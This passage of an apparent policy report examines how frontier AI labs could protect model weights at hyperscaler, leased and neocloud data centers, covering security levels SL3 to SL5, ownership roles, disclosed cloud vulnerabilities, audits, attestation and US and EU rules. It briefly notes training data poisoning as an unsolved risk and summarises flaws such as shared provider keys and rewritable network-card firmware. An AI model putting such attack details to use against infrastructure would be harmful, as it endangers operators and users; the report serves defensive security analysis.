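A hyperscaler could reply that it would have to do most of the design work only once. It could reuse the design of a shielded hall after building and testing the first one, and it could inspect parts at the factory during construction. Governments could also let companies build faster if they meet security requirements. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power, or exemptions from some building regulations, to companies that reach a given security level. An exemption that saved three months on permits would offset a three-month delay for inspections.

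The total cost also looks less extraordinary compared with what hyperscalers already spend. IFP expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, similar to the price of Amazon's government expansion. But the two figures may cover different amounts of computing power, and neither includes the income a lab loses when it can't use the site to serve customers.

None of these objections proves that a hyperscaler cannot reach SL5. Remote management, repairs and inspection are mainly problems of cost and planning. However, the strongest replies all depend on the hyperscaler designing a new site around the requirements, so they offer little help for a site that is already running.

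### Expert estimates of current and future security

The published assessments use different methods, and some of them rate labs while others rate data centers.

| Source | Date | Method | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Informal estimate from her dealings with labs | Most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; a few might have started on SL4; some were much lower |
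| IAPS | Not given; cites spending up to 2024 | Interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security | AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced states |
| IFP | Not given | Judgment of researchers behind RAND's security levels | No existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it from the most capable states |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | Target set by the SL5 Task Force after workshops and research | Labs should have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 |
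| RAND | August 2026 | Engineering design | An SL5 site that only runs finished models could be built now |

None of these assessments reports an inspection of a hyperscaler's cluster against a list of requirements, and the IAPS study didn't assign a security level to any site. Thiergart's estimate is well over a year old, but a 2026 Financial Times report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so the leading labs may not have moved far since then.

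The Task Force's date is a goal, not a forecast. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped labs would have the option of SL5 within three years, preferably sooner, and the date in the draft is the same or slightly later. She thought the necessary infrastructure work had to happen in one to two years and that the effort was already about three years late. Thiergart and colleagues also note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. SL5 is mainly meant to protect such systems, so even a project that meets the target could finish too late.

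The SL5 Task Force also wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within months of deciding to. That would be possible only if the shielded halls, suitable chips and vetted staff were already in place. A hyperscaler that started building only after a lab decided would need years.

RAND's 2026 design is for a site that would run a fixed model for a few users. IFP's writers were asking for a facility that could make full use of frontier AI, and they thought the country was years away from being able to protect its AI systems from nation-states. The two seem to contradict each other because they describe different sites.

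### SL3, SL4 and SL5 considered separately

A hyperscaler can probably bring a dedicated cluster to SL3 with its current buildings and chips. SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, mainly through software, access rules and monitoring. If the host's technicians count as insiders, the cluster also needs a barrier such as Nitro, with keys that the lab controls. A hyperscaler can't make up for careless access rules inside the lab.

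SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states. Thiergart said that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, would require industry and government to work together. On that view, a lab and a hyperscaler could reach SL4 by themselves. They would have to use the best available confidential computing, protect the hardware against people on site and separate the cluster's management plane from the public cloud. A hyperscaler's money and engineers probably make the most difference at this level. There is no public evidence that any dedicated cluster has reached SL4, and an existing site might need new accelerators to do so.

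No hyperscaler could offer Security Level 5 (SL5) for a gigawatt training site today. The accelerators don't meet all the requirements, the shielded buildings don't exist at that scale, and nobody knows how to screen training data well enough. A new site could plausibly reach SL5 around the end of the decade if its designers started from the requirements and the government helped to vet the staff. A site that meets every other requirement could still be vulnerable to malicious training data, so whether anyone can honestly claim SL5 for training may depend on research into detecting such data.

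IFP doubts that the private sector will build a Security Level 5 site without government support. It proposes that the government own the full-scale facilities and run them through public-private partnerships, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. A hyperscaler would then be a contractor instead of the owner. The government would gain control over vetting and physical defense, and the lab would have to keep its weights at a site owned by a government with its own interest in them.

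### A small secure section inside a larger site

A lab could protect a small section of a gigawatt cluster at SL5 for its most dangerous model and leave the rest at SL3 or SL4. The draft allows a protected Red Zone to share a facility with ordinary areas, as long as no network path connects them.

A section of 100 racks with 72 GPUs each would hold 7,200 GPUs. Oracle delivered 18 times as many at Abilene in one quarter. The host would need 100 shielded racks, one shielded hall and a much smaller group of vetted staff. Inspectors could also examine a far larger share of the hardware.

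IFP recommends beginning with small government pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones from scratch. The pilots would test individual SL5 measures, train staff and handle sensitive work for government users. They could also serve as "emergency" facilities for a model that a lab finds is dangerous only after training it.

The emergency plan has a serious gap, because the weights would have spent months on the ordinary cluster before the move. Moving them protects against later theft but can't recover a copy already taken. A thief needs only one copy, so the lab would also have to find and erase every checkpoint and backup outside the secure section.

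A lab could reduce this exposure by doing the first and largest part of a model's training on the ordinary cluster, then carrying the weights into the secure section on encrypted disks for the final stages. Someone who broke into the ordinary cluster would get only the unfinished model. This works best if the most dangerous abilities appear late in training and the final stages need little enough computing power to fit in the secure section. If a model is already dangerous after the first part of training, the lab has to protect the ordinary cluster too.

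The secure section would also share a site with thousands of less trusted people and machines. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that protected areas share. An attacker in the ordinary part of the site could use those systems to shut down the secure section. Readings from a shared power supply might also reveal something about the work done there, unless the host installed equipment to smooth the current. A separate building on the same campus would avoid some of these problems and still benefit from the site's guards and grid connection.

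A small secure section would do little to protect the lab's research ideas. Engineers would still develop training methods on the ordinary cluster, where a spy could copy their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such knowledge much harder to contain than weights. A state that stole the methods would still need the computing power to train its own model, so it would gain less time than if it had stolen the finished weights.

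For a hyperscaler, the most realistic form of SL5 in the next few years is a small section of a site, provided that section runs the model only for a limited group. The hyperscaler could reserve one hall at a site it is still designing, leave out the windows, strengthen the floor for shielded racks and run separate power and cooling lines. These choices cost little at the design stage, and the lab could decide later whether to pay for the rest.

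## Labs that lease or run their own data centers

A lab is most likely to get a hall designed for SL5 at a site that is being built for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both leased sites like this. Other companies usually own the buildings and run the sites, although news reports sometimes call them the labs' own data centers. The lab's security improves only if it takes over the jobs that give people access to the weights.

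### Owning, leasing, designing and operating

The table shows what each role normally gives a lab, though a contract can change most of the entries.

| The lab's role | Access to the site | Firmware | Staff | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the building | Decides who enters, unless it hires a manager to decide | No control | Chooses the site manager | No control |
| Leases the building | Can use its own locks and guards if the lease allows; the landlord usually keeps some right to enter | No control | The landlord keeps its own maintenance staff | No control |
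| Chooses the design | Decides where walls, doors and cameras go, but not who gets a badge | Can require particular servers, if the design covers them | Can reduce how many people need to enter the halls | Can reserve a protected room for the key system |
| Operates the computers | Decides who logs in, and usually who opens a server | Installs and checks the manufacturers' updates | Employs or selects the administrators | Can release keys without relying on an outside administrator |

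Operating the computers matters most for protecting the weights because it includes running the management plane. A lab that owned its building but hired another company to administer the servers would be almost as exposed to theft as one that rented everything. A lab doesn't need its own building to hold its own encryption keys, since it can do that as an ordinary cloud customer.

### Who will operate the new sites

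| Arrangement | Owner of the buildings | Runs the site | Administers the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fluidstack sites (announced November 2025) | Developers that rent to Fluidstack, at five sites | Fluidstack | Not public |
| Anthropic's preliminary leases (reported June 2026) | Not public | Anthropic, according to the report; partners, according to a later filing | Not public |
| Anthropic's Kentucky campus (July 2026) | TeraWulf | Not public | Not public |
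| Anthropic's Theseus sites (August 2026) | Macquarie's funds and GIC | Theseus | Not public |
| OpenAI's Milam County site (2026) | SB Energy is the developer | SB Energy | Not public |
| Google's own data centers | Google | Google | Google |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the Fluidstack plan as Anthropic's first major build-out done directly instead of through cloud partners. But Anthropic still relies on several other companies for the buildings. Epoch AI found that five companies had borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers that Fluidstack rents, with Google giving conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying. Anthropic leases the sites from Fluidstack, so it may have no contract with the companies that own them. OpenAI is in a similar position with Crusoe at Abilene.

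Anthropic leases the chips for these sites, more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, under separate financing. In Google's cloud, Google both designed the chips' protections and runs the chips. At these sites a different company would run them, which could improve security in one way. The benefit depends on two things that are not public: how well a TPU protects weights from the machine's operator, and whether Google's staff keep remote access for updates.

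In June 2026, Anthropic seemed to be planning to do more of the work of running data centers itself. Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relays a report by The Information that Anthropic intended to "lease and operate" data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements in the United States, for over 1 gigawatt in total. If the total was close to 1 gigawatt, the average site would use under 80 megawatts, less than one of Abilene's eight buildings uses. Having many small sites would mean more landlords to check and more entrances to guard.

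Anthropic's October prospectus contradicts the June report on who will operate the sites. Forlini reports that Anthropic's partners will manage the sites on an ongoing basis, and Global Data Center Hub describes dedicated facilities "operated on its behalf", the first of which opened in 2026. The prospectus is later and comes from Anthropic, so it is the better source. The two accounts could also be using "operate" differently, since a partner can manage the guards, cooling and power while Anthropic administers the servers.

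Anthropic leased a campus in Kentucky directly from its owner, TeraWulf, for 20 years and $19 billion, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the campus's capacity at about 401 megawatts, which TeraWulf will deliver during 2027 and 2028. Anthropic could write security requirements into this lease, as OpenAI could at Milam County.

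The August arrangement created a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, which Macquarie (2026) announced would "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus with GIC and provide most of the equity for each project. Macquarie describes the sites as purpose-built for Anthropic but also calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which normally means the main tenant but not necessarily the only one. Dina reports that the sites will serve Anthropic alone. Anthropic should get that exclusivity in writing, because a second tenant could bring its own staff into the building and depend on the same power and cooling.

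Theseus will run the sites but won't necessarily administer the servers. Information about who will administer them is missing for all of Anthropic's new sites, although it matters more to the security of the weights than who the landlords are.

### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI's lease at Milam County resembles the Theseus arrangement, except that OpenAI is supplying its own data center design and owns part of SB Energy. The minority stake may help OpenAI get its security requests taken seriously, but it doesn't give OpenAI control over SB Energy's technicians. OpenAI's hiring of facilities managers suggests it may do more of the daily work at some campuses. At the Stargate sites where Oracle owns the hardware, OpenAI remains a customer.

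Google comes closest to full control because it develops Gemini, designs the TPUs that run it, and operates its own data centers. No outside cloud company's administrators can reach Gemini's weights at those sites. Google can also build a protection into the chip, the server and the building at once, whereas Anthropic would have to negotiate with a different company for each.

But even Google depends partly on other hosts. It rents capacity from SpaceX, and *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists it among the customers of smaller AI clouds, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also sells cloud services to the public, so it has to keep Gemini's management systems separate from those the public can reach. Running its own sites doesn't protect Google from its own staff, as the theft of its chip documents showed.

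### Why the labs are moving

Anthropic's published reasons for leasing or running its own data centers are mostly about supply and cost. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs before. It therefore leases buildings early and chooses the chips later. According to Forlini, Anthropic also expects "long-term economic advantages" from its own sites. Macquarie attributes Theseus to growing demand for Claude and doesn't mention security.

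Anthropic also wants to depend less on competitors. It warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that would help them compete. The second worry is the closest Forlini's account comes to a security reason, but it concerns business information rather than theft of the weights. A new landlord would also learn how much computing Anthropic needs, though an investment fund has less use for that information than a rival lab.

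Speed is another reason, and it can conflict with security. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish sooner because each extra server could be very profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, if a gigawatt site costs about $640 million a month, as estimated earlier from Amazon's plans, each month of delay could cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in revenue. A lab facing losses that large might be tempted to skip a three-month inspection.

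Fluidstack advertises that it builds "faster than anyone on the planet" and wants to complete 250-megawatt data centers within six months of breaking ground. That leaves little time to build and test a shielded hall unless the design already exists.

Some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts run for 20 years, while its equipment leases from Broadcom run for five. One building could therefore hold four successive generations of accelerators, so a mistake in the building's design would last much longer than a poor choice of chip.

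This doesn't mean the labs ignore security, since a company may have good reasons not to discuss its defenses in a prospectus or a press release. But the known reasons for the shift explain it well enough without security concerns, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI considers hyperscalers unsafe.

### The security of smaller AI clouds

A lab that moves from Amazon to a company such as Fluidstack may be exchanging a host with decades of experience for one that is still growing quickly. Smaller clouds that specialize in AI are often called neoclouds. SemiAnalysis tested many of them for a ranking it publishes, and Nanos and colleagues reported the security results.

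Testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. They used automatic tools to compare each cluster's software with the oldest versions considered safe, looked for incorrect settings, and interviewed providers and their customers. They searched only for flaws that had already been made public, some of them more than three years earlier. To show that one customer could attack another, they ran the attack between two accounts they controlled.

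Most of the flaws described involve customers sharing equipment, which a dedicated cluster should prevent. The table's last column is an inference about how much each flaw would matter to a lab with its own cluster.

| What the testers found | What it allowed | Danger to a dedicated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control software over two years out of date | Running programs in another customer's account | Low, if the lab has its own control software |
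| One login for all monitoring data | Reading every customer's usage records, including those of a national intelligence agency | Moderate; the records could reveal when a lab trains a model |
| Incorrect security keys on an InfiniBand network | Seeing 532 machines and connections, some of them other customers' | Low, if no other customer uses the network |
| A container flaw that Nvidia had already fixed | Breaking out of an isolated workspace and controlling the virtual machine beneath it | High, if the lab runs users' programs on servers that hold weights |
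| One provider key that opened every server in a cluster | Full control of all of them | High |
| An open path into a server's network card | Changing the software that controls the server's traffic | High, if someone else used the machine first |

The provider's key is the most worrying of these for a lab. Someone who stole it could have logged in to any server in that cluster as an administrator, even if a lab had exclusive use of the hardware. A lab can remove such a key from its servers only if it administers them and knows the key exists.

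The network card is a less obvious risk. Nvidia's BlueField card contains a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system, and many providers use it to isolate customers from each other. In its default mode, anyone with administrator rights on the server can reach this computer and replace its software. Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't undo the change. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server that allowed this access. On a used bare-metal cluster, a previous customer could have left malicious software on thousands of cards. The new operator can guard against this by reinstalling the software on each card and switching it to a stricter mode that blocks access from the server.

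Only a handful of providers automatically monitored security announcements. Most of the others installed updates monthly or less often, which SemiAnalysis considers too slow.

The providers' replies varied:

- One blamed a missing InfiniBand key on the rush to give SemiAnalysis the machines before it had finished setting them up. The provider key that opened every server was on the same cluster, so it may have been a temporary arrangement too.
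- The marketing team at another asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or reword a finding because it could damage the brand. It said that engineers had fixed the fault by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test.
- Some providers answered slowly, argued or didn't respond. SemiAnalysis then told their customers and investors.

Every provider fixed the problems, or confirmed in writing that it was fixing them, within the 90 days SemiAnalysis allowed. One fixed a serious vulnerability within a week.

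These results show that basic mistakes were common enough to find with public information. They don't show how common, because Nanos and colleagues chose striking examples and didn't report how many of the 25 providers had each fault. They named few of the companies they criticized, so their findings can't be used to judge Fluidstack. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these providers and benefits from the attention. Among the hyperscalers, Microsoft's Azure passed several checks but ran an outdated Nvidia driver in one test.

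Unlike most of these customers, frontier labs take bare-metal clusters and generally limit the operator to read-only access, according to Nanos and colleagues. Anthropic therefore probably administers the operating systems at its Fluidstack sites, even if Fluidstack runs everything beneath them. This arrangement avoids most of the faults in the table but leaves the host in charge of firmware and repairs.

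### Does more control make the weights safer?

The argument for leasing or running a site is that a spy could bribe or impersonate each outside administrator, so a lab should be safer if it replaces them with its own staff. The lab could also build a management plane that no public cloud account can reach. With control of the building, it could install its own cameras, choose the guards and prepare a data hall for SL5.

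A lab loses some protections by leaving a hyperscaler. Nitro is part of Amazon's servers, so Anthropic wouldn't have it in a leased building filled with TPUs. Nvidia's confidential computing can replace some of Nitro's protections at sites with recent Nvidia chips. Otherwise, the lab would have to develop its own way to stop administrators from reading memory, and those administrators might now be its own employees. It would also have to hire people who can secure firmware and notice an intruder in a cluster of tens of thousands of servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already employ many such people.

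The separation between companies also protects the weights. At a well-run cloud site, the host's technicians can touch the servers but don't have the encryption keys, which are held by lab engineers who can't enter the building, so a thief may need help from both. If the lab does everything itself, one corrupt manager might be able to arrange both kinds of access. The lab can recreate the separation with separate teams and two-person rules, but those teams still answer to the same executives.

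In the invented figures used earlier for Abilene, the lab contributed 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of theft and the operator contributed 0.5. If the lab takes over the operator's work, the operator's 0.5 points disappear. But if the lab's inexperience raises its own chance of compromise from 2 to 3 percent, its contribution rises to 1.5 points, which cancels the reduction.

Good technical barriers at the host make the move even harder to justify. If they cut the operator's contribution to the risk to 0.1 points, the lab is worse off once its own chance of compromise passes 2.2 percent. A lab therefore gains most from the move when the host's barriers are weak, and little when the host's staff can't read the weights. The calculation counts only theft of the weights by compromising one of the two companies. It leaves out theft ordered by the host's own executives, which is a stronger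 reason to leave a host that is also a competitor, such as SpaceX.

Most of Anthropic's new arrangements fall between these cases, because a partner will still run the site. Anthropic may be replacing Amazon's technicians with Fluidstack's or Theseus's, without Nitro to limit what they can do. *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800 permanent jobs* (O'Brien, 2025) indicates how many people could be involved. Even if only a quarter of those employees entered the computer halls, Anthropic would have 200 people to vet, most of them probably employed by other companies. It could gain a lot by insisting on the right to vet them and to approve every account on the management plane.

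The new sites also add to Anthropic's existing hosts instead of replacing them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Together, that is about 31 percent of the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations that *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) found in a later version of the filing. Anthropic also has agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

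Since a thief can choose the weakest host, Anthropic could keep its most valuable models only at the sites it controls best. The software that already assigns its work to different providers' chips could enforce this rule. An attacker who took over that software might be able to send the weights to the weakest host, so the software needs as much protection as the keys. The rule would also be expensive, because Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies whether or not it uses their machines.

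## What outsiders can check about a cluster's security

If Anthropic kept its most valuable models only at the sites it controls best, nobody outside the company and its hosts could confirm it. Customers, investors and regulators have to rely on the evidence these companies offer, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

### Five forms of assurance

- **A promise** is a public statement about security, such as a lab's safety policy.
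- **A contract** gives one company a legal claim if the other breaks its terms.
- **An audit** compares a company's controls with a list of requirements. An outside firm usually carries it out.
- **A penetration test** is an attempt to break in, made with the owner's permission.
- **A hardware attestation** is a chip's signed report of the software it started.

| Form | What it would prove about a dedicated cluster | To whom | For how long |
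|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | What the company is willing to state in public | Anyone | Until the company changes its policy |
| Contract | What the host owes the lab | The two companies, and a court if they disagree | The contract's term |
| Audit | That the listed controls existed or worked in the areas examined | Usually customers who agree to keep the report confidential | The date or period examined |
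| Penetration test | Whether one team found a way in | Whoever ordered the test | Until the systems change significantly |
| Attestation | That genuine hardware started approved software | Whoever checks the signature, normally the lab | Until the next restart, if nobody tampers with the running machine |

A design review, such as the one NCC Group did of Amazon's Nitro, is closest to an audit, but it covers only the plan.

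It is easy to read too much into a clean penetration test. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a capable state could get into a cluster, and that a hired team would find a way in 60 percent of the time if one existed. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the state could get in falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29 percent

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a state could break into a cluster, and that a much weaker test team would find a way in only 10 percent of the time when the state could. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the state could break in falls only to 47 percent. The numbers are invented, but a clean result means little to outsiders who don't know who did the testing and what the testers were allowed to try.

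Attestation gives the strongest evidence about a single machine, and a lab could in principle let outsiders check the attestation reports too. Outsiders would still have to trust the lab's list of machines, because the lab could publish valid reports from 30,000 servers and leave out an unprotected backup that held the same weights.

### Why common certificates fall short

Cloud companies often show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, either how they were designed on a certain date or how they worked over several months. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing security risks. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

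A company decides which parts of its business its SOC 2 report covers. The report can also leave out a subcontractor's controls, as long as it discloses this. Oracle could therefore have a clean report that doesn't cover Crusoe's buildings at Abilene.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared these two standards and several others, including NIST's general catalog of controls, with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It doesn't consider the standards wrong. They work well in the ordinary data centers they were designed for, but some of their assumptions fail at a training site:

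- **Where to inspect traffic.** Ordinary standards concentrate on data entering and leaving the building, which a firewall can examine. Most traffic in a training cluster stays inside, and the links between accelerators have no point at which to inspect it or enforce a rule.
- **What a checkpoint is.** An auditor may treat a checkpoint as an ordinary backup and ask only whether the company can restore it. The standards don't do enough to control who can open it.
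- **What to call an attack.** The industry has no common terms for events such as weight theft or tampering with a checkpoint. This makes it harder for a lab and its host to plan a joint response.
- **Stray signals.** Few standards ask for protection against radio and electrical emissions outside classified sites.

A host with both certificates probably runs an ordinary data center competently, which is useful to know because SemiAnalysis found basic mistakes at many smaller AI clouds. But the certificates don't show that the host could stop a state from copying a checkpoint.

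The Foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an "overlay", a supplement that adapts them to AI clusters. Until that overlay exists, operators should record each place where an ordinary control doesn't fit and what they use instead. An auditor could then at least check the substitutes.

According to the analysis, which covers only single-owner sites, other ownership models make the problem much more complicated. When a partner owns the cluster, one auditor may examine the lab and another the host, without either checking whether the two companies would notice an attack that crosses from one to the other.

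### What NIST's draft covers

Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, published on July 27, 2026, is the US government's first step toward such a supplement. NIST took comments until September 25 and doesn't seem to have issued a later version by early December.

The draft divides an AI data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. It adapts NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, which already includes tailored controls. Guo and Tomlinson describe threats and offer basic recommendations, such as continuously checking every user and device and requiring human approval for critical actions. The draft isn't a checklist, so no company can be certified against it, and private companies don't have to follow it.

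It also covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the following to a related project:

- the site's perimeter, buildings and physical infrastructure
- the systems that control power and cooling
- the supply chain
- the people involved in operations

They describe attacks by insiders and through suppliers, but only as threats to the computers. At Abilene, the draft would cover almost nothing that Lancium and Crusoe do. It would cover Oracle's management plane but not the vetting of Oracle's technicians.

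Guo and Tomlinson mostly consider shared data centers, where operators, model owners and users all have reasons to distrust one another. A dedicated cluster run by a partner has one tenant but several companies in charge, so it falls between these data centers and the Foundation's single-owner sites, and neither analysis was written for it.

The draft is more useful on how to check security. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a traditional audit covers a single point in time, while an AI data center changes all the time. They want automatic, real-time records of who used administrative access and what happened to the data. A lab that received these records directly from its host could learn that someone had changed a server's firmware without waiting for a yearly report. Outsiders would benefit only if the companies shared the results.

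### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models, to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is normally the lab, which can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

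| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Labs that sign the Code | Developers of very large models with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Protection of weights | Name the attackers to be stopped; keep a register of every device and place that stores the weights; encrypt them; restrict physical access | Publish a description of how the company secures unreleased weights |
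| Deadline for reporting a theft | Normally 5 days after the lab learns of it | 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Duties of a company that only hosts | None | None |

Neither text has separate rules for weights on another company's machines. The EU Code comes closer, because its register of every place that stores the weights has to include the hosts' sites. It also mentions confidential computing and outside security reviews, though a lab can choose other measures that achieve the same aims.

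Suppose an Oracle technician sold a copy of an OpenAI model. OpenAI would have to report the theft to the EU's AI Office and show that its protection had been adequate, even though Oracle employed the thief and ran the machines. Oracle might have to answer to OpenAI under their contract. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law for cloud and data center companies, could also require Oracle to report a serious incident, but it is less clear how it would apply to a site in Texas.

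Under California's SB 53, OpenAI wouldn't have to report the theft unless someone died or was injured. The state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI had failed to follow its own published framework or made false statements about it. If OpenAI had honestly described weak protection and followed that description, the theft alone wouldn't put it in violation. Oracle would have no duties under SB 53 unless it also developed frontier models. A host that does develop them, such as Google, has duties for its own models but not for a customer's.

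These texts leave several questions open:

- The Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could reasonably get access to the weights. A host's technician might or might not be a "contractor", the same kind of ambiguity that caused the dispute over Anthropic's policy.
- The EU's reporting deadline runs from when the lab learns of the theft. If a host takes weeks to tell the lab, the regulator also waits.
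- Microsoft may hold licensed copies of OpenAI's models under its own keys. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's register has to include them, or which company would answer for a theft from Microsoft's own product.
- SB 53 lets a developer remove details from its published framework to protect trade secrets or security. Readers may therefore be unable to tell how it treats hosts.

The labs' own policies don't fill these gaps. Anthropic can keep its check of major contracts private. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes regular audits by outside firms among its security controls. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection based on RAND's security levels. These commitments depend on a model's abilities, so they presumably apply wherever the weights are stored. However, neither 2025 document sets out specific duties for a host.

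### What Anthropic's securities filings reveal

Anthropic's plan to go public has made its hosting arrangements much easier to trace. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that contains its prospectus, is dated October 26. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic amended the filing a week later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put total computing commitments in the new version at $895.4 billion and noted that Anthropic had added text on AI safety.

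Sean reports that Anthropic's payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft fall due only as those companies deliver the capacity. This could give Anthropic some power over security if its contracts let it reject any server that failed attestation, because the host wouldn't be paid for that server. It is not public whether the contracts allow this.

Some of the most useful details come from other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors found SpaceX's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with Anthropic in SpaceX's prospectus. A separate company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic, and its roughly $35 billion of debt appears in pieces across four other companies' filings. CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but didn't include it in any filing. An outsider has to use all these documents to assemble a full list of companies with a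 role in Claude's computers, and could still miss a host.

The filings also show that Anthropic has a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". These probably include its hosts Amazon and Google, which have both invested in the company. If so, those shares give them little formal say over how Anthropic protects its weights from them.

The reported terms of Anthropic's agreements with its hosts are mostly about money rather than security. None of them specifies which company must secure each layer of a cluster, or who would pay if a host lost the weights. Outsiders can learn more from CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI because CoreWeave filed the text of the agreement, including the clauses on incidents and access to data. Anthropic's agreements may contain similar clauses, and they probably limit what each company can claim from the other.

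A prospectus is better evidence than a press release because investors can sue over materially false statements in it. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for it. Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the November amendment, carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of the original filing repetitive and routine. Companies write the section on risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so readers can't judge how likely a theft is from a warning that one could happen.

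Anthropic will have to give investors more information once its shares trade publicly. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rules cover systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so they would apply to a theft from a host's cluster. The company must also describe each year whether it has a process for managing security risks from outside providers, though a general description would satisfy this requirement.

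### Secrecy and independent review

Labs have good reasons to keep some details secret. A list of unpatched machines, a guard schedule or the size of transfer that triggers an alarm would help an attacker. Anthropic gives about two pages to model weight security in one of its risk reports, which is more than 100 pages long. It also redacts an entire appendix, including the title, so readers can't tell whether it concerns security.

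Secrecy also hides weak protection. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had no connection to a foreign government. If customers and investors can't tell a well-protected cluster from a poorly protected one, a lab gains little commercially by paying for the better one. IAPS argues that a security standard for AI data centers would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers, and let governments demand it when they buy or approve exports.

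Much of what outsiders need would be of little use to a capable state. A lab could publish the following for each host:

- whether the lab or the host controls the keys
- whether every server must pass attestation before it receives a key
- whether the lab's security commitments cover theft by the host's staff and executives
- when an independent team last tested the cluster, and whether it was allowed to test the host's systems and buildings

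An honest answer could still expose a weakness. If a lab admitted that one host holds its keys, attackers would know to focus on that host. The lab could fix the problem before publishing, and disclosure is partly meant to prompt such fixes, but a fix that depends on new chips might take years.

Confidential review by an independent body would avoid most of this conflict. The reviewers would read the contracts, visit the sites, question staff at both companies and try to break in. They would give the full findings to the lab and the host, and perhaps to a government agency. The public would get a short statement of the security level reached, the date, the sites examined and any important exceptions.

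An outside body that reviewed several labs' clusters would need permission from every company with a role in each cluster. A lab can open its own offices to reviewers, but at Abilene it would also need Oracle and Crusoe to agree, so the right to bring in reviewers has to be in the contracts. The reviewers' files would describe weaknesses at several labs and would need to be protected as well as the model weights are. If the labs chose and paid the reviewers, the labs could favor lenient ones. Few private teams could imitate attacks by the most capable states, so the reviewers might need help from an intelligence agency.

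Reviewers also have no agreed standard to use. The SL5 draft is unfinished, NIST's draft leaves out the buildings and staff, and RAND didn't intend its levels for certification. A review could start with narrower questions that have clear answers, such as whether a host's administrator can read the memory of a running server. Repeating the tests after major changes would matter more than a single thorough inspection.

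Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting evaluators inside the company, but making its other proposals for slowing frontier development conditional on the whole industry taking part. Evaluators based at Anthropic could check its access rules and key management. To judge what a host's technician could do, they would also have to visit the host's sites. They should choose the sites themselves, because a lab would naturally show them the best ones.
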